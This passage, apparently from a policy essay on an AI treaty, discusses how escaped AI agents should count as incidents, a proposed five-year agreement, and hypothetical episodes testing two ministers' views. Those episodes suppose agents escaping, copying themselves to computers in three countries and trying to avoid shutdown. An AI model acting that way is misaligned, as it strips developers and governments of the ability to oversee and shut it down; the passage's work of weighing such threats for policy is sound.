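The drafters would also have to decide whether a stopped escape counts as an incident. If it does, the cap might never rise, since one database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents of all kinds in 2025. If only harmful incidents count, a contained escape would look the same in the record as no escape at all, which would build the reassuring reading into the treaty. A better test would record each escape, how long people took to notice it, and which safeguard stopped it.

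Finke recommends that the agreement last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties then disagree, they could extend it for two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. An official reassured by five quiet years would thus have to persuade other governments, and perhaps the organisation's experts, that those years were informative.

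### Episodes that would test each reading

The reassured minister in the grid example would struggle if every planned safeguard had worked as designed and the agents had escaped anyway, because he could no longer promise that engineers would fix a mistake. His position would be worse if the agents had copied themselves to computers in three countries, because the developer's shutdown would stop only some of them and his government couldn't order anyone to switch off the rest. He would also struggle if nobody could tell whose agents they were, or if the developer refused to answer the phone.

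The alarmed minister would find it hard to maintain that the next generation of agents will be beyond control if several companies had stopped escaped agents, and each had noticed the escape within a time it had published beforehand. The agents would have to be more capable than their predecessors and try to avoid shutdown, or she could say they had been easy to stop. Outside investigators would need complete logs, or she could say the companies had missed something. If some of the agents had crossed a border, however, she could still ask for a duty to notify, because people on the other side wouldn't have known that anyone was monitoring the agents.
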